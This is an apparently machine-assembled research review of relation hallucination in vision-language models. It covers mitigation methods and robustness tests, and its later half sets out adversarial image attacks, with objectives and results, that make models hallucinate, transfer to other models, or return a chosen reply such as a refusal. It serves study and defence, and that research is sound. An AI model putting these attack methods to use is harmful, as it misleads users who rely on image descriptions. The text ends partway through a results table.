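*ChainMPQ* (Wu, Wang and Cai, 2025) states that relation hallucinations account for nearly 40% of all hallucinations, citing Reefknot. But all of Reefknot's questions are about relations, so its results can't show what share of all hallucinations involve relations. The figure may come from Reefknot's error rates. The 12 models tested got 37% of the perceptive yes-or-no questions wrong on average, and LLaVA-1.5 got 37.7% wrong.

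When 38% of relations are wrong, the share of all errors that involve relations can still vary widely. Suppose a set of captions mentions 1,000 objects and 300 relations, and 114 of the relations (38%) are wrong. If 10% of the objects are also wrong, relations account for 114 of 214 errors, or 53%. If 30% of the objects are wrong, relations account for 114 of 414, or 28%. To measure this share, researchers would have to count every kind of error in the same texts.

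There is better evidence that models make more errors about relations than about objects. Wu, Ji and colleagues tested models on both, using images from the same dataset. LLaVA-1.5 was 78.3% accurate on objects and 71.2% on relations, and Qwen-VL was 86.6% and 79.2% accurate. The share of "Yes" answers implies that LLaVA-1.5 accepted about 41% of the absent objects and 55% of the false relations. *Mitigating Action-Relation Hallucinations in LVLMs via Relation-aware Visual Enhancement* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on 1,500 R-Bench images, four models were more than 90% accurate on objects and about 15 points less accurate on actions.

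### Visual inertia

In *Attention at Rest Stays at Rest* (April 2026), Gong, Zheng and colleagues attribute relation errors to attention that stays fixed on one part of the image, which they call visual inertia. To describe a man beside a birthday cake, a model has to find the man and the cake, then attend to his mouth and the flames to determine whether he is blowing out the candles. If its attention stays on the cake, it may write that he is, because people near birthday cakes often do. They also found that strengthening attention to the whole image, as PAI does, steadily improved LLaVA-1.5's F1 on POPE, by up to 3.1 points, but helped on Reefknot only when the increase in attention was small.

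In one study, researchers had LLaVA-1.5 7B describe the relation between two named objects and compared 500 correct descriptions with 500 hallucinated ones. The model's attention moved around the image less when it hallucinated. In a separate sample of about 1,000 descriptions, the model got the relation right 58.3% of the time when its attention moved least and 71.2% when it moved most.

The measure of movement is crude because it numbers the 576 patches row by row, so moving one patch down counts as 24 steps and moving one patch sideways counts as one. The link is also a correlation and may not be causal. Attention may move further when two objects are far apart, and such pairs may be easier to judge for other reasons.

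Gong and colleagues therefore also made attention more persistent on purpose. At each step they mixed in the attention from the previous step with a weight λ, then rescaled the result. Mixing also changes how concentrated attention is, so they ran a control that matched the concentration using only the current step. These are the accuracies on Reefknot's yes-or-no questions:

| λ | Previous attention mixed in | Control |
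|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| 0.25 | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| 0.5 | 54.5% | 59.7% |
| 1 | 47.7% | 55.9% |

Mixing in the previous step's attention reduced accuracy more than the change in concentration alone. When the researchers first shuffled that attention among the patches, accuracy was 59.4%, so its location seems to matter. But the answer to a yes-or-no question is normally the first word the model writes, so the attention carried into it comes from reading the question, not from writing earlier words. The experiment therefore doesn't directly test what happens in the middle of a long description.

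Their correction, IVE (Inertia-aware Visual Excitation), keeps a running average ã of the attention each patch has received and compares it with the current attention a:

rise = (a − ã) / √(ã(1 − ã))

If the rise exceeds a threshold of about 3, IVE multiplies the patch's value vector, which attention mixes into the current token, by 1.10. If a patch has above-average attention without such a rise, IVE multiplies its vector by a number between 0.90 and 1, using lower numbers for patches that have dominated more often before. Few patches can qualify as newly important, because a patch that usually gets 0.0002 of the attention would need about 0.043, more than 200 times as much.

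| Model (7B) | Reefknot, yes-or-no | Reefknot, four options | Hal-Eval, relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 64.4% to 67.2% | 43.7% to 46.0% | 52.7% to 57.7% |
| InstructBLIP | 56.3% to 59.1% | 39.9% to 42.9% | 49.8% to 54.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 72.1% to 74.8% | 44.9% to 47.5% | 62.4% to 67.8% |

Hal-Eval is a benchmark that tests objects, attributes, relations and events separately. IVE's gains are modest but consistent. On Reefknot's yes-or-no questions, VCD improved LLaVA-1.5 by only 0.3 points over greedy decoding. IVE took 6% to 12% longer than normal decoding. Its settings were tuned for each model on held-out Reefknot questions, and with one shared configuration LLaVA-1.5 reached 66.1% instead of 67.2%.

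It is less clear that IVE works by correcting relations in particular. With IVE, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE rose from 83.3% to 90.5%, a much larger gain than on Reefknot. But the 83.3% matches Leng and colleagues' result for sampling, a weak baseline that probably exaggerates the POPE gain. On Hal-Eval, LLaVA-1.5 improved more on relations than on objects, attributes or events.

### Attention to where the action shows

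Relation-aware visual enhancement (RVE), which Qin and colleagues presented in May 2026, is based on the opposite diagnosis, that the image gets too little attention. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, image tokens made up 87.8% of the input but received only 4% to 16% of the attention from the third layer on. RVE strengthens only the parts of the image that show the action.

To find these heads, the researchers gave the model pairs of questions that differ in one verb, such as "Does a man hold a surfboard?" and "Does a man ride a surfboard?", and looked for the heads whose attention to the image changed most between the two. For a new image, RVE takes the five most sensitive heads in each selected middle layer and finds the 5% of image tokens they score highest, which is 28 tokens in LLaVA-1.5. It drops any tokens that the five least sensitive heads also score highly, since these tend to be background. For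 the remaining tokens, it raises the attention score s in every head of the layer to s + |s|, which is PAI's formula with α = 1.

| Accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 7B | Uncorrected | RVE |
|---|---|---|
| R-Bench instance, spatial | 60.9% | 75.2% |
| R-Bench instance, action | 62.9% | 74.5% |
| R-Bench image, spatial | 78.2% | 79.1% |
| R-Bench image, action | 78.1% | 79.1% |
| MMRel real photographs, spatial | 50.3% | 54.6% |
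| MMRel real photographs, action | 71.1% | 78.1% |

The large gains on R-Bench's instance questions probably come mostly from answering "Yes" more often. The correct answer is "Yes" for 2,896 of the 3,768 questions, so always answering "Yes" would score 76.9%. Wu, Ji and colleagues avoided this problem by testing models on equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" questions, but Qin and colleagues apparently did not. Qin and colleagues' accuracy and F1 figures for actions imply that correct "Yes" answers rose from 51% to 72% of all questions, while correct "No" answers fell from 12% to 2%. For spatial relations they report only accuracy, but the same shift would explain its rise to 75.2%.

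The starting score also looks too low. In the balanced test by Wu, Ji and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 accepted about 96% of the true statements about boxed objects and 89% of the false ones. At those rates, it would score about 76% on the full set without any correction. Qin and colleagues may have used a different prompt or read the answers differently.

Saying "Yes" more often gives no such advantage on MMRel, because half of its statements are false. Its swapped spatial statements also name the same two objects as the true ones. More attention to the dog and the cat may confirm that both are there, but the model still has to determine which is on the left. An accuracy of 54.6% is only slightly better than guessing.

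The best evidence for RVE is its result for actions in MMRel. False "Yes" answers fell from about 28% to 19% of all questions, while false "No" answers rose only from 1% to 3%. Here the model said "Yes" less often, so RVE doesn't simply push every answer in one direction. But when Gong and colleagues rebuilt RVE from its description and tested it on Reefknot's yes-or-no questions, LLaVA-1.5 improved only from 64.4% to 65.2%.

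### Asking in steps

ChainMPQ, introduced in October 2025, replaces one question with six. For "Does the dog chase a disc in the image?", the model first answers two questions, where the dog is and where the disc is. It then answers three questions that each leave out one part of the relation: what the dog is chasing, what is chasing the disc, and how the dog and the disc are related. It answers the original question last, with its earlier answers in the prompt.

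ChainMPQ also stores up to 20 image tokens that received the most attention during each relation question and adds a bonus to their attention scores in later steps. This carries old attention forward, which did harm in the experiment by Gong and colleagues. Both results can be right, because ChainMPQ carries over a small selection from questions about the same relation, while the experiment mixed in everything from the previous step.

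| Model | MMRel: uncorrected | MMRel: best other method | MMRel: ChainMPQ | R-Bench image: uncorrected | R-Bench image: best other method | R-Bench image: ChainMPQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 59.0% | 63.5% | 65.2% | 71.2% | 75.9% | 76.0% |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 57.6% | 64.5% | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 66.1% | 71.4% | 73.5% | 79.9% | 81.0% | 83.9% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 71.4% | 74.5% | 75.2% | 82.3% | 84.0% | 85.1% |

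ChainMPQ beat every other method, but often narrowly. The best alternative was always either a single constrained prompt or Detect-then-Calibrate, the correction that Zheng and colleagues proposed with Reefknot. Because models are less certain of wrong answers about relations, Detect-then-Calibrate adjusts the logits with those of an intermediate layer only when the model is unsure. Neither alternative needs the five extra answers that ChainMPQ generates. The MMRel scores combine several kinds of relation, so they don't show whether asking in steps helps a model tell left from right.

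### Rotated and noisy images

Newer commercial models do much better on upright photographs. *When Relations Break* (Shin, Sridhar and colleagues, May 2026) tested three of these models on selected questions from all three benchmarks, then repeated the test with every image turned 90 degrees clockwise.

| Test | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reefknot, yes-or-no | 76.6% to 73.0% | 75.4% to 71.7% | 72.3% to 65.2% |
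| Reefknot, four options | 88.5% to 82.6% | 86.1% to 80.9% | 80.1% to 73.3% |
| R-Bench | 80.2% to 78.5% | 76.0% to 48.9% | 79.7% to 72.7% |
| MMRel | 89.8% to 58.8% | 90.9% to 53.3% | 64.0% to 30.5% |

Part of the collapse on MMRel may not be hallucination. If a picture of a dog to the left of a cat is rotated 90 degrees clockwise, the dog is now above the cat. A model that then answers "No" to "Is the dog left of the cat?" describes the picture as shown, but the benchmark counts the answer as wrong. Shin and colleagues argue that people mentally turn such a picture upright. This argument is more convincing for a cup on a table, where gravity shows which way is up, than for two animals side by side. The ambiguity doesn't explain the losses on actions, since a man riding a bicycle is still riding it when the photograph is rotated.

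Turning the images upright before GPT-5.1 saw them almost removed the problem on Reefknot. A small detector identified the orientation correctly for more than 99% of the images, and with the rotation corrected, GPT-5.1 scored within half a point of its results on the upright originals. With four options, it answered 73.8% of the perceptive questions correctly, against 74.1% for the originals. Telling the model in the prompt that the image was rotated barely helped. The researchers didn't report this correction on MMRel, where rotation did the most damage.

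Noise had smaller effects. The types tested were blur, random bright and dark pixels, coarse pixels and oversaturated colours, all at a mild level. On Reefknot's four-option perceptive questions, GPT-5.1's score fell from 74.1% to between 62.2% and 64.8%. On the other parts of Reefknot, it fell by about two to six points.

On MMRel, blur lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy from 89.8% to 86.7%, and cleaning the images raised it to 89.3%. On R-Bench, Shin and colleagues report that noise lowered accuracy by 9 to 12 points and that cleaning didn't help, but they seem to have subtracted the R-Bench scores from the MMRel baseline. Compared with R-Bench's own baseline of 80.2%, only oversaturated colours lowered accuracy, by about two points, so cleaning had little lost accuracy to recover.

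## Inducing hallucination through attention sinks

Blur and rotation make a photograph harder to read, but they don't target any particular weakness in a model. Someone who can run a vision-language model can find such a weakness by calculating which small changes to the pixels will push the model's internal state in a chosen direction. *Mirage in the Eyes*, which Wang and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025, used such changes to strengthen attention sinks while a model writes a caption. The researchers had found that captions match the image less well after a sink, so they expected stronger sinks to cause more hallucination.

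The altered images raised the hallucination rate of all four open models attacked, usually by a few percentage points. The increase is probably real, because random noise of the same strength had no such effect overall, but it is less clear that the sinks caused it.

### The attacker's goal and access

The attacker wants captions that contain more false objects, attributes and relations but still read normally. A garbled answer would warn the user, and a company could filter it out. Wang and colleagues mention assistants and customer service tools that accept images from users, and add that manipulated content could spread online. Someone might then unknowingly upload an altered photograph.

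The attacker needs full access to one open model, called the surrogate, to compute the changes. This includes its weights, attention maps and the vectors inside its layers. The attacker can then work out how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's attention or its vectors. The finished image may also mislead other models, including commercial ones whose weights the attacker can't see.

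The perturbation budget ε limits how much each pixel can change. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so at ε = 8/255 a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. Wang and colleagues tested budgets of 2/255, 5/255 and 8/255.

### How the attack strengthens a sink

The surrogate first captions the image, and the program then looks for the token in the caption that is most likely to become a sink. Because the vectors of sinks tend to resemble those of the image and prompt, the program calculates a similarity for each caption token i and picks the token with the highest value:

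similarity(i) = cos(hᵢ, h̄)

Here hᵢ is the token's vector in an intermediate layer, and h̄ is the average vector of all the image and prompt tokens. The cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers instead of thousands, and h̄ was (0.6, 0.8). If the vector for "frisbee" was (1, 0), the one for "park" (0, 1) and the one for the full stop (0.8, 0.6), their similarities to h̄ would be 0.60, 0.80 and 0.96, so the program would choose the full stop.

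It then changes the pixels to reduce the sum of two terms. The attention term is low when the tokens after the chosen token k attend strongly to it:

attention term = average of −log a(i, k) over the later tokens i

In the earlier attention map for "A car is", the full stop received weights of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.60 from the three words, so this term is 0.54. If the altered image raised all three weights to 0.90, the term would fall to 0.11. Each word would then have only 0.10 of its attention weight left for the image and the rest of the text.

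The embedding term is low when the chosen token's vector resembles the average input:

embedding term = max(0, σ − similarity(k))

If the threshold σ was 0.98, the full stop's similarity of 0.96 would leave a term of 0.02. Once the similarity reaches σ, the term is zero and a further increase brings no benefit.

Making a token more like the average of the input can cause hallucination because an average over hundreds of image patches contains little detail about any one of them, such as where the frisbee is. Wang and colleagues attribute hallucination to sinks that summarise the image only in part, so they added the threshold to keep the summary incomplete. The formula only stops rewarding more similarity above a certain level, and doesn't control which part of the image is missing from the summary.

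The complete objective is:

minimise attention term + α × embedding term, with no pixel changed by more than ε

The number α sets the relative weight of the two terms. After each adjustment, the model captions the image again and the program reselects a token, because the caption's wording may have changed.

Many earlier attacks started from a target sentence and altered the image until the model was likely to write it. To cause hallucination this way, an attacker would have to write a plausible false caption for each photograph. The attack by Wang and colleagues needs no target, because the model produces attention weights and vectors whatever caption it writes, but the attacker can't choose which errors appear. *Attention Hijacking* (2026), a later attention-based attack, aims for a set reply, such as a refusal to help.

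### The man at breakfast

In the paper's main example, LLaVA-1.5 captions a photograph of a man at a dining table with a bowl of cereal. The paper shows four captions from successive stages of the attack:

| Stage | Chosen token | What the caption describes |
|---|---|---|
| First | "items" | A man with a bowl of cereal, and a cup that isn't there |
| Second | "is" | A man holding a spoon |
| Third | "hand" | A man holding a bowl in his hand |
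| Fourth | Full stop | A woman holding a box of cereal |

The chosen token changed from a word with a concrete meaning to a punctuation mark, as Wang and colleagues expected. But the change wasn't steady, since "hand" came after "is". The captions began to include false actions, and by the last stage they described the man as a woman.

When the researchers gave the altered photograph to InstructBLIP, it still described a man, but described him as holding an open box of cereal and added three seats along each wall. The altered photograph therefore caused errors in the second model too, but these did not include the woman from the first model's description.

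In another example, InstructBLIP described a dog leaping for a frisbee at a swimming pool, but when given the altered image, it described the setting as a stadium with a large audience. These examples were selected by the researchers, so they show what the attack can do but not what it usually does.

Human experts also sorted the errors in the captions into five types: wrong main objects, wrong numbers, wrong attributes or relations, inventions described in detail, and inventions mentioned in passing. Open models were more likely to invent things, while commercial models more often gave objects the wrong attributes or relations. Wang and colleagues describe this breakdown only for the attacked captions, so it doesn't show whether the attack changed the mix of errors or just increased their number.

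### Results on the attacked models

The four open models were InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5 and Shikra, all built on language models with about 7 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues asked them for detailed descriptions of HalluBench images and had GPT-4 compare every sentence with the annotations. The main score is HSR, the share of sentences that contain a hallucination, averaged over images.

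GPT-4 appears to be a fairly reliable judge for this task. *Beyond Hallucinations*, which introduced the benchmark, checked GPT-4's decisions on about 250 sentences from 20 images. When GPT-4 was given extra human-written facts about each image, 97.8% of the sentences it marked as hallucinated really were, and it found 92.3% of all the hallucinated sentences. Without those facts, the figures were 88.8% and 89.4%. Wang and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the facts.

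They also tested random noise with the same budgets. The table shows the changes in HSR, in percentage points, with beam search:

| Model | Original image | Attack, 2/255 | Attack, 5/255 | Attack, 8/255 | Noise, 2/255 | Noise, 5/255 | Noise, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 62.9% | +2.0 | +5.5 | +3.9 | −2.6 | +0.4 | −2.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.6% | +0.6 | +2.7 | +5.5 | −2.3 | −0.5 | −2.2 |
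| MiniGPT-4 | 58.1% | +3.3 | +2.9 | +6.5 | +5.2 | +3.0 | +0.6 |
| Shikra | 53.0% | +3.1 | +4.9 | +3.4 | +3.1 | −1.1 | −1.2 |

MiniGPT-4 had the largest increase, at 6.5 points. Its captions averaged 2.55 false sentences each, up from 2.31, or about one more in every four captions.

The paper emphasises that up to 75.7% of the words in captions of the altered images were hallucinated. That figure is for LLaVA-1.5, where the share was already 71.7% with the original images. Captions of the altered images were also shorter, so the average number of hallucinated words per caption fell from 79 to between 63 and 75, depending on the budget.

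In some cases, the attack did no better than random noise. At 2/255, noise raised MiniGPT-4's rate by 5.2 points, while the attack raised it by 3.3. The two had about the same effect on MiniGPT-4 at 5/255 and on Shikra at 2/255. A larger budget didn't always strengthen the attack, which had a greater effect on InstructBLIP and Shikra at 5/255 than at 8/255.

The attack looks stronger with greedy decoding and top-p sampling, where HSR was higher under attack than with noise in all 24 comparisons. The largest increase was 10.3 points, for Shikra with greedy decoding. Across all three decoding procedures, the attack raised HSR in all 36 combinations of model, procedure and budget, by 4.4 points on average. Noise raised it in only 15, and the average change was a fall of 0.5 points. The attack's average effect also grew with the budget, from 3.0 points at 2/255 to 4.2 at 5/255 and 6.2 at 8/255.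 Such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

Any single figure is much less certain. Wang and colleagues don't report confidence intervals or the number of images they captioned, although the full benchmark has 200. The noise results give a rough idea of the uncertainty. They ranged from −5.0 to +5.2 points, with a standard deviation of 2.2, so an increase of two or three points in one row of the table could easily be chance.

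### High rates before the attack

With beam search, the models hallucinated in more than half of their sentences before anyone altered the images. These rates are hard to reconcile with other measurements. LLaVA-1.5 7B's rate was 59.6% here, but *Beyond Hallucinations* reports 36.7% for the same model on the same benchmark, also with beam search. It averages the score differently, but that probably doesn't explain the whole 23-point gap.

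The decoding procedure also affects the hallucination rate more than it should. On the original images, LLaVA-1.5's rate was 59.6% with beam search, 48.0% with sampling and 45.2% with greedy decoding. In the CHAIR tests by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, beam search and greedy decoding differed by less than half a point on this model. With greedy decoding, the attack raised LLaVA-1.5's rate to at most 53.0%, which is still lower than the rate for the original images with beam search.

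Human evaluation supports the direction of the effect but suggests that GPT-4 may overestimate its size. Two experts marked the hallucinations in captions from two models, with greedy decoding and a budget of 8/255. They found that HSR rose by 2.8 points for MiniGPT-4, compared with 3.0 in GPT-4's evaluation, and by 5.1 points for LLaVA-1.5, compared with 7.9. The experts also found slightly fewer hallucinations overall than GPT-4 did, which Wang and colleagues attribute to details missing from the benchmark's annotations.

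The captions of the altered images stayed fluent and had about as many sentences as before. An attack can also increase hallucination by making the model keep writing, but a user would notice a change like the one Wang and colleagues cite, where answers became eight times longer. GPT-4 rated the quality of the captions, but its instructions covered only grammar, spelling, punctuation, word choice and sentence structure. A caption can score highly on all of these while describing the wrong scene, so the ratings show that the errors would be hard to spot from the writing but don't show whether the captions remained useful.

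### Transfer to other open models

An attacker usually can't compute gradients on the model they want to mislead. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the images computed on each open model on the other three. The table shows the percentage-point changes in HSR with beam search. The budget appears to be 5/255 for images computed on InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5, and 8/255 for the others.

| Images computed on | Tested on InstructBLIP | Tested on MiniGPT-4 | Tested on LLaVA-1.5 | Tested on Shikra |
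|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | +5.5 | +3.7 | −0.2 | +3.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | +6.1 | +6.5 | +1.2 | +5.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | +2.5 | +2.7 | +2.7 | +10.9 |
| Shikra | +4.6 | +2.7 | +5.2 | +3.4 |

The attack transferred well. Including the results for greedy decoding and sampling, the rate rose in 35 of 36 transfer tests, by 4.3 points on average, about the same as on the attacked models themselves.

The largest increase, 10.9 points, came from giving images computed on LLaVA-1.5 to Shikra. This is unlikely to be a fluke, because the same pair of models produced increases of 10.7 points with greedy decoding and 9.6 with sampling.

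Wang and colleagues point out that transfer worked best between models with the same type of vision encoder. InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 both use an EVA encoder, while LLaVA-1.5 and Shikra use a CLIP encoder. Averaged over all three decoding procedures, the increase was 6.8 points between models with the same type of encoder and 3.0 points between models with different types.

### Short answers to questions

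Wang and colleagues also tested the models on OK-VQA, a set of questions about MSCOCO images that often require outside knowledge. Five people had answered each question. A model's answer counted as fully correct if at least three of them had given it, and partly correct if one or two had.

With greedy decoding, the largest fall in accuracy on an attacked model was 7.7 points, for LLaVA-1.5 (from 60.0% to 52.3%). The largest fall in a transfer test was 9.0 points, for InstructBLIP on images computed on MiniGPT-4. But accuracy rose in 7 of the 36 transfer tests, by up to 3.0 points, and Shikra did slightly better or worse on several sets of altered images, with no clear pattern. Wang and colleagues suggest that limitations in the human answers caused the increases.

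Chance is at least as likely an explanation. The paper doesn't report the number of questions, but all the accuracies are multiples of a third of a percentage point, which is what a test with 100 questions would produce. With so few questions, an accuracy of 56% has a standard error of about five points. Comparing answers to the same questions before and after the attack reduces the uncertainty, but how much depends on how many answers changed in each direction, which the paper doesn't say.

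Lower accuracy also doesn't necessarily mean more hallucination. A model might recognise everything in the picture but lack the knowledge to answer, or it might answer correctly in different words from those the five people used.

### Commercial models

The researchers sent altered images to two commercial models from 2024. The share of hallucinated words in the models' captions rose by 3.4 percentage points for GPT-4o mini and 5.3 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The abstract lists GPT-4o among the affected systems, but the experiments used only its smaller version, GPT-4o mini.

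These increases are well below the largest for an open model, 12.7 points for Shikra when given images computed on LLaVA-1.5. They are also within the range that noise produced on open models, since random noise at 5/255 raised the share of hallucinated words in InstructBLIP's captions by 5.3 points with beam search. The paper reports no noise test for the commercial models, so the results don't show that the attack affected them more than any slight damage to the image would have. The models' accuracy on questions also fell, but that result has the same weakness.

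Wang and colleagues emailed their findings and examples to the companies, including OpenAI and Google.

### Are the sinks responsible?

The attack is an intervention, so in principle it is better evidence that sinks cause hallucination than the correlations in *OPERA*, which studied the same four open models. But changing an image to strengthen a sink can also make an object in it, such as a bowl, harder to recognise, and the model may then hallucinate even if the sink has no effect.

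The transfer results are easier to explain by such damage than by stronger sinks. Two models with the same type of encoder would receive similarly distorted visual features, whatever their language models did with them. Images computed on LLaVA-1.5 also affected Shikra more than images tuned to Shikra's own attention did, with all three decoding procedures, and more than twice as much with beam search. If stronger sinks were the main cause, the images tuned to Shikra should have affected it most.

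The drops in accuracy on OK-VQA support the same conclusion. Most answers are only a word or two long. A column in the attention map needs several later words to form, so a sink in such a short answer would have little chance to affect it.

Wang and colleagues show attention maps in which the attacked caption has a pronounced column. They don't report how much the number or strength of sinks increased across all the test images, or whether the images with the largest increase also produced the most hallucination. The published results combine the attention term and the embedding term, so we can't tell from them which matters more.

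Random noise is too weak a control to show whether the attack's effect depends on the sinks that Wang and colleagues identified, because it isn't tuned to affect the model. A better control would use the same perturbation budget as the attack and disturb the visual features as much, but without strengthening a sink. Another would strengthen attention to a randomly chosen token. If these control images caused as much hallucination as the attack, its effect would not depend on those sinks.

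Research on other sinks doesn't decide the matter either. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* uses sink scores to detect hallucination in text-only models, but the scores could predict hallucination without sinks causing it. In *Shallow Focus, Deep Fixes*, Zhang and colleagues reduced hallucination by strengthening sinks, but those sinks were image tokens, while the attack targets tokens in the caption.

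### Replication and newer models

No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment or tested the attack on newer models. The four open models date from 2023 and either encode an image at a single fixed, low resolution or compress it into a small set of vectors. Current models often use different encoders and process more visual detail, so an increase of a few points on LLaVA-1.5 is weak evidence of how the attack would affect them.

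Wang and colleagues limit misuse by releasing their code only on request and for research purposes, and by keeping the altered images confidential, so others can replicate the work only with their cooperation. A new test could address the main gaps in the original by using several hundred images, reporting confidence intervals and running a noise baseline for every model, including commercial ones.

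## Other ways of making a model hallucinate on purpose

Strengthening attention sinks makes captions less accurate, but the attacker can't choose what the model invents. Other methods try to make the model mention a particular object, produce a particular sentence or leave out something specific, and some do so without hidden changes to the pixels. Their reported success rates range from under 1% to over 95%, partly because researchers count different things as success.

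*VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) separates two outcomes that such rates often mix. An attack disrupts an answer if the model writes something different from what it would have written about the original image. It injects content if something the attacker chose appears in the answer. An attack that changes the caption of the frisbee photograph to "a collage of coloured shapes" disrupts it, and one that makes the caption tell the reader to visit a website the attacker chose also injects content.

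Neither outcome is the same as visual hallucination. A reworded caption can still be accurate, and a refusal contains no false claim about the image, even if the attacker chose the words.

### Generated images that look natural

*GHOST*, presented at ICLR in 2026, generates new images that make a model report an absent object. It might start with a picture of a park without a dog and search image embeddings, vectors that summarise what an image shows, for one that makes the model report a dog although the picture contains none. A diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise, then turns this embedding into a picture.

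The result looks natural and stays close to the original, but contains subtle misleading cues. In the park, a cue might be a brown bush shaped a little like a dog.

Checking that the object is absent matters more here than in attacks that add faint noise, because the diffusion model could draw an actual dog, and the vision-language model would then be right to report one. The search is meant to keep the object out, and the researchers also checked the finished pictures with quantitative measures and human evaluation. The human check is especially important because a cue that misleads one vision model could also mislead an automatic test built on another.

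The method succeeded more than 28% of the time, compared with about 1% for earlier methods that relied on existing data. The models tested included GLM-4.1V-Thinking, which reasons in writing before it answers. Images made for Qwen2.5-VL also caused GPT-4o to hallucinate 66.5% of the time. This rate is higher than 28% probably because it covers only images that had already misled Qwen2.5-VL. If so, and if the method succeeded on Qwen2.5-VL about 28% of the time, roughly 19% of all attempts would have misled both models.

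The images probably transfer well because their cues are visible, so any model that relies on similar cues can make the same mistake. Training a model further on the images reduced its hallucinations, which suggests that developers can partly correct the weakness the images reveal.

### One altered photograph for many questions

Someone who alters a photograph usually doesn't know what the user will ask about it. Attacks that raise the probability of a chosen reply to one question often fail when the question changes. *Attention Hijacking* (May 2026) examined these failures in InternVL-2.5 and found that the words of the chosen reply attended mainly to the image when the attack worked on a new question, but not when it failed.

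The new attack therefore makes the chosen reply more probable and also makes the words of that reply attend more to the image and less to the text. The basic attack only raises the reply's probability. The attacker needs full access to the model. The table shows how often the model's output matched the chosen reply character for character at ε = 16/255.

| Model | Attack | Same question | Rephrased question | Unrelated question |
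|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Basic | 69.2% | 52.0% | 23.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Attention hijacking | 98.0% | 86.0% | 67.4% |
| InternVL-2.5 8B | Basic | 92.8% | 34.1% | 3.5% |
| InternVL-2.5 8B | Attention hijacking | 97.8% | 97.1% | 95.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Basic | 26.8% | 12.2% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Attention hijacking | 88.0% | 79.0% | 66.2% |

The researchers also tested the method without its attention term. On InternVL-2.5, with a refusal as the chosen reply, success on the original question stayed at 100%, but success on unrelated questions fell from 99.6% to 14.0%. This is better evidence for the role of attention than the published tests of the attention-sink attack provide.

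PAI strengthens attention to the image to reduce hallucination, but here the same shift makes the model less reliable because the image carries the attacker's signal.

To test hallucination, the researchers used images and questions from POPE and chose "No, there is nothing in the image" as the target reply. They computed each altered image with one question and tried it with five others. The altered images succeeded on 95.6% of the other questions, compared with 39.6% for the basic attack. But the unaltered images scored 22%, so the test can't have required the exact sentence, which a model would be unlikely to write about an ordinary photograph. If it counted any "No", some successes were correct answers, because half of POPE's questions are about absent objects. The attack also makes the model deny objects that are in the image, which is a different error from inventing objects.

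### Replacing one object with another

Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (September 2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, tried to make a model see one image as another, such as a dog as a cat. They altered the source image so that each visual token resembled the token at the same position in the target image. They compared the tokens after the adapter, in the form the language model receives. The method uses no question, so the result doesn't depend on guessing what the user will ask.

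They tested 469 pairs of MSCOCO images and counted an attack as successful only if the model passed three separate tests: naming the cat as the main object, answering that there was a cat, and answering that there was no dog. The attacker again needs full access to the model.

| Budget | Qwen2.5-VL: says the cat is there | Qwen2.5-VL: passes all three | Qwen3-VL: says the cat is there | Qwen3-VL: passes all three |
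|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38.8% | 6.8% | 35.0% | 8.7% |
| 4/255 | 79.5% | 33.0% | 80.6% | 38.2% |
| 8/255 | 96.4% | 66.1% | 98.3% | 64.4% |

The strict rate is the more reliable of the two because each image was labelled only with its main subject. A photograph of a dog may also contain a cat, and a model that reports the cat would be right. Unlabelled objects could therefore account for some of the "Yes" answers at 2/255, but they can't explain why the model names the cat as the main object and denies that the image contains a dog.

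Two other attacks show that inserting an object and erasing one are separate tasks. An attack that pushed the model's answer towards the word "cat" passed all three tests only about 24% of the time, often because it inserted the cat without removing the dog. Raising the budget from 4/255 to 16/255 didn't help. With PA-Attack, which the researchers adapted for this purpose, the same increase raised the rate at which the model denied the original object from 7.5% to 31%, but the model named the new object in only about 0.5% of cases.

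Incomplete replacements can also mislead the model. At 4/255, 42.4% of the altered images made Qwen3-VL report the new object but failed at least one of the other tests. The model often merged the two pictures into one plausible scene. Even in a successful example, it described the target's tabby cat lying on the source's sunlit stone steps.

On video, the attack passed all three tests for 35.9% of 128 pairs at a budget of only 1/255. It alters only the frames that the model samples, so the attacker has to know which frames those are.

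Zhang and colleagues measured the smallest change that works under ideal conditions. They didn't test whether the images survive compression or affect other models, and on LLaVA-1.5 their method didn't converge in the time allowed. GPT-5.6 Sol judged all the answers, and nobody compared its judgements with human ones. This matters less here than for long captions, because every answer in the strict test is "Yes", "No" or the name of an object.

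### Breaking the link between image and text

An attacker without access to a model can compute an image on a surrogate model, and that image may also fool the target. *On Evaluating the Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) uses CLIP as the surrogate. Its method, MABA, alters a photograph until its CLIP vector no longer matches that of the correct caption. MABA also weakens the features that distinguish one part of the image from another, and uses a trained stand-in for the target model's adapter.

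They tested seven models on 1,000 MSCOCO images at ε = 16/255. None of the models has the same vision encoder as the surrogate. GPT-4o rated how closely each caption matched the meaning of human captions, and the ratings are shown here on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Caption match: original | Caption match: altered | Question accuracy: original | Question accuracy: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
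| BLIP-2 (OPT-6.7B) | 77.3 | 56.1 | 57.9% | 40.4% |
| MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna-13B) | 63.7 | 16.4 | 48.0% | 31.3% |
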